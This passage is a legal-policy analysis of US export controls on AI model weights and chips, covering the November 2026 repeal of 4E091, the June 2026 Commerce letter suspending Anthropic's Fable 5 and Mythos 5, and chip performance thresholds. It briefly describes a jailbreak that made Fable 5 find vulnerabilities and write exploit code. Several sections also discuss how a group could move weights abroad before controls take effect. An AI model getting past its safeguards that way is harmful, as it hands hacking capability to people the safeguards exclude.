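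The policy may change again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

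### How BIS would probably classify weights now

Closed weights no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List. Their former entry, 4E091, dated only from 2025, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls it the first export control on model weights. The weights of a general-purpose model are therefore most likely EAR99, the label for unlisted items.

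The weights of a model trained specifically to guide missiles might fall under another entry or under the State Department's separate rules on arms exports. Exporters normally classify their own products, but a developer that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling.

The change also affects access to weights within US developers. EAR99 technology rarely needs a license under the deemed export rule, so a developer can give almost any foreign worker access to its weights, including contractors whom the exemption in the January 2025 rule would not have covered.

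EAR99 weights are still more restricted than published ones, which are outside the EAR. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once developers have published weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. BIS can still intervene when closed weights are exported, but only if another part of the regulations requires a license.

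### Embargoes, listed parties and forbidden uses

Nearly everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, needs a license for Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Treasury Department sanctions apply as well. Russia and Belarus also face broad restrictions.

China is not treated this way, despite the US arms embargo. Most destination-based controls on China cover items on the Commerce Control List, so an EAR99 file can generally go there unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a license requirement. As the regulations are written, a US developer could now send its best weights to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai without a license. The government seems unlikely to allow this, since BIS can impose a license requirement by letter, as Commerce did with Anthropic in June 2026. But BIS would have to learn of the plan in time.

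The Entity List covers some of these transfers, because exporters need a license to send many of the organizations on it any item subject to the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls on listed parties to their affiliates, but it suspended that extension in November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, a developer does not need a license to send weights to an unlisted subsidiary just because its parent company is listed. If the suspension ends, the developer will also have to check who owns the data center that receives its model.

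The limits on weapons uses also cover EAR99 items. An exporter needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. It also needs one if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item is for military-intelligence work in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS's rule on ordinary military users in China has traditionally covered only certain listed items.

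These limits depend on what the recipient plans to do, whereas 4E091 depended on how much computation went into training the model. A developer that sends a frontier model to a Zurich company for customer service doesn't need a license just because the model might be able to help design a pathogen. The January 2025 rule would have required a license for that transfer.

### Engineers who move abroad

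An engineer who emigrates is free to use her general skills abroad, but explaining her employer's unpublished methods to someone there counts as an export. This makes little difference to most AI researchers, because the methods for training a general-purpose model are probably EAR99, like the weights. An engineer could tell colleagues in Zurich what training data her former employer chose without breaking export law, although the employer could sue her for revealing trade secrets.

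Chip designers have to be more careful. Several AI developers design their own chips, and the technology for making advanced chips is on the control list. The November 2026 rule extended the license requirement for this technology to Singapore and the four other countries it added. An engineer might need a license to explain the design of an advanced AI chip to a new employer in one of those countries, but not to explain how to train a model on it.

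Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what Americans do, even if nothing they handle comes from the United States. A "US person" needs a license to support work on weapons of mass destruction or certain missiles, or to support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes taking a job or performing a service that the person knows may help with such work.

US citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they live, so section 744.6 still binds an American who moves to Zurich. It also covers companies organized in the United States, including their foreign branches. A French researcher on a work visa is a US person only while she is in the United States. If a developer's staff moved to Paris together, the restrictions would still apply to the US citizens and permanent residents among them, but no longer to those who had been in the United States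 on work visas.

BIS has used section 744.6 against a commercial industry before. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed licenses to support certain advanced chip factories in China, because the chips might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

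BIS would find it harder to do the same to an AI company in a friendly country. The Export Control Reform Act ties BIS's power over US persons' activities to weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military, security or intelligence services. A Zurich company that sells a chatbot to banks has no obvious connection to any of these. If the company worked for its host country's intelligence service, BIS would have a stronger case for new restrictions, but the current ones on military intelligence don't name Switzerland or the Gulf states.

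### Copying weights to a friendly country today

Suppose a US developer wants to copy its best closed model to a data center it rents in Zurich. The weights are subject to the EAR because they are of US origin and unpublished. If they are EAR99, sending them to Switzerland does not in itself require a license. The developer must still check that neither the data center's operator nor any other recipient of the weights is on a US list, and that it has no reason to expect a forbidden use. If both checks pass and BIS has not sent the developer a letter about this model, the developer can start the transfer immediately, without applying to or notifying BIS.

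The table compares this with the January 2025 text's requirements for a model above the threshold. The last column assumes that the weights are EAR99 and that BIS has not sent a letter.

| Who receives the weights | January 2025 text | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data center in Germany | No license if the site met the security requirements | No license |
| A new company that the developer's leaders found in Zurich | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
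| A local partner in the United Arab Emirates | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| A commercial company in Shanghai | License, with a presumption of denial | No license unless the company is listed or plans a forbidden use |
| Any company in Iran | License, with a presumption of denial | License |

The repeal also ended the security requirements, because they were conditions of License Exception AIA. A developer no longer needs guards, dedicated devices or a program against insider threats to store its weights abroad without a license, though it still has commercial reasons to protect them.

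The export rules therefore do little to stop a developer's leadership from moving the weights abroad. A faction that copied the weights without permission could still be prosecuted for theft, but if the export needed no license, BIS would have no violation to pursue. A Swiss data center that ran the stolen copy would not breach the ban on dealing in unlawfully exported items either, because that ban applies only to violations of the export rules.

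BIS could restore a control on weights at any time, but if it gave notice, the group could export the weights before the control took effect. In January 2025 BIS gave companies four months to comply. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, which is still long enough for a 10-gigabit link to transfer a one-terabyte model more than 300 times. Once the weights are in Zurich, a new control could require a license before the group sends them to another country or gives them to another user in Switzerland. It would not bring the weights back, and the group could probably keep running its copy.

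## The June 2026 order to Anthropic: controlling one company's models by letter

The Commerce Department can require a license for a particular model by writing to the company that holds it, even without a listed control on weights. It first did this in June 2026, with two models made by Anthropic. Commerce wanted to cut off people who used the models over the internet, and 4E091 would not have done that even if it had been enforced, because it did not cover that kind of use.

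### The power to "inform"

Most of the limits on weapons and military-intelligence uses in Part 744 of the EAR depend on what the exporter knows. Several sections of Part 744 also let BIS "inform" a company that certain exports risk being put to such uses. The company then needs a license for those exports, whatever it believes about its customers.

Under Section 744.22(b), the version for military intelligence, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries, or divert it to the agencies that do this work. The item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List. Closed weights are subject to the EAR even if they are EAR99, so BIS can apply this power to them.

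BIS can announce such a requirement in the Federal Register or notify a single company, and a private notice takes effect immediately. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to publish the notice or show the company its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China, and that a public rule often follows.

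Sometimes the public learns of a letter only from the company. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed licenses to sell its H20 chip to China. The National Law Review found that the only public record of this requirement was a filing to investors, in which Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position in July 2025 and published nothing about that either.

BIS can also act without review by the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

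### From launch to withdrawal in three days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a program called Project Glasswing.

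At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main clause, which required a license before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the covered acts: taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. This list matches the definitions in the EAR. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

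These terms still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that shutting out foreign researchers could have removed some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

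The order was in force for 18 days:

- June 14: more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it.
- June 16: Bloomberg published the text of the letter.
- June 23: Legion LegalTech, an American company that had been using Fable 5, sued the government in Washington.
- June 26: in a second letter, Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipient was on an attached list of "trusted partners", called Annex A. He also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reuters counted more than 100 companies and institutions on the list, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. The letter left the order on Fable 5 in place.
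- June 30: Commerce lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made promises in return. According to Lutnick, it agreed to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work on standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

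The license requirement ended for both models on June 30, but Anthropic still limited who could use Mythos 5. It had never offered the model to the public, and it chose to coordinate with the government before giving it to more partners at home and abroad. These facts reconcile the conflicting accounts of whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic stated on June 30 that the controls on both models were gone, and Stanciuc reported the same. S&P Global, however, wrote in July that Commerce had "partially reversed" the order, and The National Law Review wrote that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions. After June 30, Anthropic could have given Mythos 5 to a British bank without breaking the June 12 order, but it would probably have asked Washington first.

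### The jailbreak behind the order

Lutnick did not explain in the letter what Anthropic had done wrong. The company believed he sent it because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

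Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

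Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on the evening of the order, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it. These are the company's own tests, but outsiders could repeat them, and the government has published no analysis that contradicts them. Kessler told Congress only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily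 strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking capabilities. This does not prove that Commerce acted in bad faith, since officials may have believed what Sacks described. But bad faith is very hard to rule out when officials have the power to single out a company without giving reasons.

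### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

When a user in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, a server runs the model and sends back text, but the weights stay on the server. Commerce treated this remote use as a "release" of the model to a foreign person, which no export authority had done before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the EAR's definitions do not support this. A deemed export is a release of technology or source code, and a release must reveal something about that technology or code. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. A person who asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or source code.

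BIS itself had told companies much the same for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Critics take this as a sign that BIS did not already have the power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

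The government could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this to its models by distillation. On this argument, if enough answers amount to a partial copy, then providing them releases the technology. Harvard Law Review compares such answers to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The comparison seems right for ordinary customers. It is less convincing for someone who sends millions of prompts to train a rival model, but Lutnick's order covered everyone.

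Rozenshtein describes another argument the government could make, that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Commerce Control List includes certain tools for breaking into computers, so a detailed answer about how to build one might qualify, and sending it to a foreign customer would plainly be an export. But this argument would justify controlling only those answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. The letter also named no listed item that the models would help anyone build. To block all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

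The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the rule that published software is not subject to the EAR. The argument would normally fail because Anthropic keeps the weights secret. But it works quite well as a reply to the government, because if using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone who wanted a subscription.

Under the rules as they stood in June 2026, the critics have the better argument about access, but their argument does not extend to the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and copying them to a server in Zurich is an export under any interpretation of the rules.

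### Grounds for a worldwide ban

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in only certain countries, but the order covered every country and every foreign person. A Canadian programmer in Vancouver therefore needed a license on the same terms as a Chinese military intelligence officer.

The government's best defense of the order is the risk of diversion. BIS may act where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with foreign military intelligence, even if the first recipient is harmless. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, confirms that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. A license requirement for China alone would have been easy to get around, because anyone can open an account in Canada and pass the answers on to Beijing, and Anthropic admitted that it could not tell where its users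 came from.

The same section, however, refers to "specific" exports, and a requirement covering every export of a product to everyone in the world hardly seems specific. If it counted as specific, BIS could ban foreign sales of anything a spy might buy through an intermediary. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A narrower order might have covered only accounts with signs of a link to the listed countries, or required Anthropic to verify its customers' identity.

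Lutnick's other legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide control better. It also expressly allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

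But section 4817 applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, with a period for public comment. Commerce listed artificial intelligence as a possible emerging technology in November 2018 and asked for comments, and the government could argue that this was enough. Critics could reply that a request for comments on a field as broad as AI does not identify two models that Anthropic released more than seven years later. Kessler's testimony that no interagency review took place would support them.

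Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the practical case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the release first and settle the technical questions afterwards. This is a strong argument for some emergency power but a weaker one for this order, which had no expiry date and did not specify what Anthropic had to fix.

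### What a court could review

A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. People who believe a federal agency has misread the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from those provisions.

Two kinds of claim remain. The first is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress gave it. Courts require much more than an ordinary legal error, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that BIS had no power to put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington found the claim unlikely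 to succeed.

A company can also argue that the order violates the Constitution. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly said so.

Legion's lawsuit used both routes. The company makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. A week later Commerce lifted the order, so Legion no longer needed most of what it had asked the court to do.

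Almost any developer challenging such an order would struggle to get a ruling in time. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on February 27, 2026, and a court blocked parts of that action on March 26. That took 27 days, which is quick for a federal case, but the export order lasted only 18. A developer that depends on a newly released model may therefore be better off negotiating than suing, even if it expects to win, and Anthropic did negotiate.

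### Are model weights speech?

In the 1990s two American academics sued over export rules that required a license to put encryption software on the internet. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in California sided with him. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a duty to get the government's permission before speaking. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get prompt review in court.

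Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason.

Neither case produced a final answer. The California court withdrew the Bernstein decision so a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the encryption rules before that panel ruled. Junger's case went back to a lower court under the new rules. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the debates of that period as settling that the government can control intangible code. That matches what BIS has done since, but the courts never settled when a license requirement for publishing code is constitutional.

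A developer who wanted to publish weights could use much of the reasoning in Bernstein. Researchers share weights so that others can study them and build on them, and the "is informed" power gives officials wide discretion with hardly any review, which the judges objected to in Bernstein. But the judges also stressed that people read and write source code, and nobody writes weights by hand or can understand an idea by reading a trillion numbers. Weights are closer to object code, and courts have been more willing to uphold restrictions on code that are based on what it does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court in New York upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

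The free-speech argument is much weaker for a private group that moves its weights in secret. An engineer who copies a file to her own server in Zurich is not communicating with anyone. She would have a better claim if she published the weights, but she would not need it then, because the EAR does not cover published weights.

Because the model's answers are text that people read, Legion could separately argue that it had lost a source of information, which Americans have a constitutional right to receive. The government would reply that the order applied only to foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. Legion also relied on a law that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review treats this law as a limit on sanctions, not on the EAR. Section 4817, however, bars Commerce from using it to control technology that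 the sanctions law exempts, so the argument may matter for one of Lutnick's two grounds. Legion would still have to persuade a judge that an AI system's answers, or the system itself, resemble a book.

### A letter to a group that wants to leave

Commerce would have a stronger case if it used a letter to stop a developer from moving its weights abroad. The letter could name a model and require a license to send its weights to any country. The developer could not argue that nothing leaves the United States, because it would be sending the file abroad. BIS would still have to find a risk, and a commercial data center in Switzerland has no obvious link to foreign military intelligence. But BIS could repeat its January 2025 argument about theft from trusted companies.

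The order to Anthropic shows how quickly a letter can work. The company received it at 5:21 p.m. and, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, had disabled both models worldwide by midnight. Anthropic had offices, customers and investors in the United States and was preparing to go public. Its managers risked prosecution if they disobeyed, and up to 20 years in prison if the violation was willful. A developer whose leaders mean to stay in the country will nearly always comply.

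Leaders who plan to move abroad have less to lose, and they could also act before the government does. Commerce knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it to the public, and about the jailbreak because word of Amazon's research had reached the government. Officials might know nothing about a model that a developer uses only internally, or about a plan to copy it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. This would give officials more warning, but it is voluntary, so a group planning to leave could decline. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested to Congress that BIS could restrict the models of companies that don't take part, a threat that works on those that expect to keep doing business in the United States.

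Even a letter that arrives in time works only if the group obeys it. Between 5:21 p.m. and midnight, a 10-gigabit link could transfer a one-terabyte model about 30 times. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can trace machines by serial number but cannot trace copies of a file. Fable 5 had a chokepoint because every customer depended on servers that Anthropic controlled, but a copied file has none.

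An order worded like the June 12 letter would also apply only to exports, so leaders who received it could still store a properly encrypted copy of the weights in Zurich.

If the weights were already abroad and in use, a letter could forbid the group to send them to a third country or give them to anyone else. Whether it could also stop the group from selling use of the model depends on the dispute about access. Under Commerce's theory, the group would need a license for every foreign customer and even for its own foreign staff, so it could not lawfully run a business in Zurich. If the critics are right, it could keep the weights on its own server and sell the model's answers throughout Europe.

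It is also unclear whom a letter binds. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and an "is informed" requirement applies to the person BIS informs. Employees who copied the weights against the company's wishes might argue that BIS had not informed them. Prosecutors would probably answer that the employees knew about the order, and could charge them with theft in any case.

### Who decides who gets frontier AI

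A power that could stop a developer from moving abroad also lets a few officials decide who may use the strongest models. By the end of June 2026, they were doing so for two companies. Commerce approved the list of organizations that could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No one reported an order to OpenAI. According to CNA, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

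Members of Congress objected too. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Without published reasons, outsiders can't check whether officials are treating rivals alike, or notice if they leave alone a group they favor.

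Neither Anthropic nor Rozenshtein concludes that the government should have no such power. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. A statute could, for example, let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately but require the department to give its reasons within days and defend them before a judge. Officials could still act almost as quickly as they did on June 12.

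Foreign governments have a different complaint, because American safeguards would not give them any say. At the G7 summit in June, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies, and the economies that build on their products, would both suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) similarly warned that the order risked discouraging foreign customers from building on American AI at all. Those customers have other suppliers, such as the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish its weights. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major programming leaderboard. A government that wants a frontier model that American officials cannot switch off also has a reason to welcome a developer that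 offers to bring one to its country.

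## Licenses for advanced chips: which chips, which countries, which buyers

A group that has moved its weights abroad still needs chips there. BIS took closed weights off the Commerce Control List in November 2026 but kept advanced chips on it. Whether a shipment needs a license depends mainly on how powerful the chips are, which country they are going to and where the buyer has its headquarters.

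### How BIS measures a chip

A chip comes under 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic it can do at its peak, is high enough. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers (National Law Review, 2026). The formula doubles the rate because each operation counts as two steps, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum.

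BIS counts the rate in trillions per second. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Since 2023, the main paragraph of 3A090 has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

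BIS looks at density because AI developers run many chips together, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of only 3,958 but a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and 3A090 would still cover it. To get the density below 5.92, Nvidia would have to spread each small chip over more than 669 square millimeters, which would make it very expensive for its speed. Even then, a second paragraph of the entry, for slower data center chips, would cover it.

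Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China, falls just outside that second paragraph. Its TPP is 2,368, below the paragraph's threshold of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2 for slower chips. BIS therefore had to use a private letter to control the H20 in April 2025.

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, was easier to avoid because it covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia limited its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second, renamed it the A800 and sold it to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

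TPP is an imperfect guide to how fast a chip can train a model. The National Law Review puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at about 54,000, 3.4 times that of the H100. But the B300 gets this score from arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, and developers mostly train with longer ones. In training, the B300 is only about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

Servers and other equipment that contain 3A090 chips come under 4A090. Some servers have a different classification number because they also encrypt data. BIS marks these with the letter "z" and applies the chip controls to them too, so a company cannot avoid a license by building the chips into other equipment.

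### US control over chips made in Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and AMD design. Many of these chips never enter the United States. A chip might go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data center in London.

US law covers them through a foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h) of the EAR. It applies to a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 definition if either of these is true:

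- The chip is a direct product of certain US technology or software, such as American chip-design software.
- The factory that made it, or a major piece of the factory's equipment, is itself a direct product of such technology or software.

TSMC's most advanced factories use American machines, so the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip they make. BIS can therefore require a license for these chips, though it does not require one for every shipment.

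A private group might design its own chip and pay a foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by other companies) to produce it. BIS presumes that advanced logic chips from foundries are 3A090 chips for data centers, unless the designer is one it trusts or the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left foundries fewer ways to do so. It also requires a license, whatever the destination, before a foundry transfers certain 3A090 chips for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized".

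According to Holland & Knight, a company can be an authorized designer only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which list close partners of the United States. This excludes Israeli companies, among others. A new company in Zurich might therefore qualify, while one in Singapore would need BIS approval. Designing an advanced chip takes years, so this would not help a group that wants to start work soon after it arrives.

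### Which countries needed a license before November 2026

BIS's first chip controls, in October 2022, required licenses for exports to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes them as an effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS soon extended the license requirement to Macau.

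In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to countries that might pass chips on to China, using the existing country groups in the EAR. A shipment needs a license if the destination is in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes), unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, which list partners that BIS trusts more. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so shipments there need a license. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt because it is in A:6. Britain and Switzerland are in A:5 and in none of the three D groups. According to Legal 500, shipments to about 40 countries need a license under this test.

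The January 2025 rule would have replaced this list with a license requirement for the whole world, and with three tiers of countries:

| Countries | Who needed a license | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Companies from outside this tier | None for companies with headquarters in the tier |
| Most other countries | Most buyers, except for small orders | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 |
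| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | All buyers | Presumption of denial |

The country quota equaled about 50,000 H100s, and small orders did not count against it. Each customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. With 1,700 H100s, a private group could have run about 100 copies of a trillion-weight model, but a training run of 10^26 operations would have taken more than four and a half years.

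Companies that wanted to build larger data centers in the middle tier could apply for a standing authorization. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the authorization would have let them build in specified locations without applying again for each one. Under the version for companies from the United States and its allies, a company could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

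A US developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could therefore have put 7,000 in Malaysia, but it could not have moved all its computing abroad while it held the authorization. This is the closest BIS has come to limiting how much of its own computing power a US developer may move abroad. But a developer that wanted to move chips only to Britain or Germany avoided the limit. It didn't need the authorization, because License Exception AIA covered chips as well as weights and had no cap for those countries.

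BIS never enforced any of this. After May 2025 it went back to enforcing the 2023 list, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* notes.

### Buyers with headquarters in China

In 2023 BIS also added a test based on the buyer. A company needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or for one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. China is the most important of these countries, and Hong Kong counts as part of it. Before this change, a Chinese company that could not import chips to Shanghai could buy them through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

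The Commerce Department caused confusion in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule. That rule had rewritten the section listing license requirements for chips, so some companies concluded that they could again sell to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement still applied. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says instead that Commerce itself had created the gap in the rules, and that nobody knows how many chips were shipped under it in the meantime.

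BIS probably has the better legal argument where a company sold chips directly to a Chinese subsidiary, because section 744.23 of the EAR has contained the same headquarters test since 2023 and is separate from the provisions that BIS promised not to enforce. But BIS did not act as if the law had always been clear. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS's guidance let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had. BIS has since claimed that the test also covers some cases in which a Chinese company only rents the chips. That claim is much more disputed.

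For a private group from the United States, this test matters mostly when the group raises money. A company that the group's founders set up in Zurich can buy chips without a license. If a Hong Kong company later acquires the Zurich company and becomes its ultimate parent, every further shipment of advanced chips to Zurich will need a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. An Emirati or Saudi parent would not have this effect, because neither country is in D:5.

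### H200 sales to China

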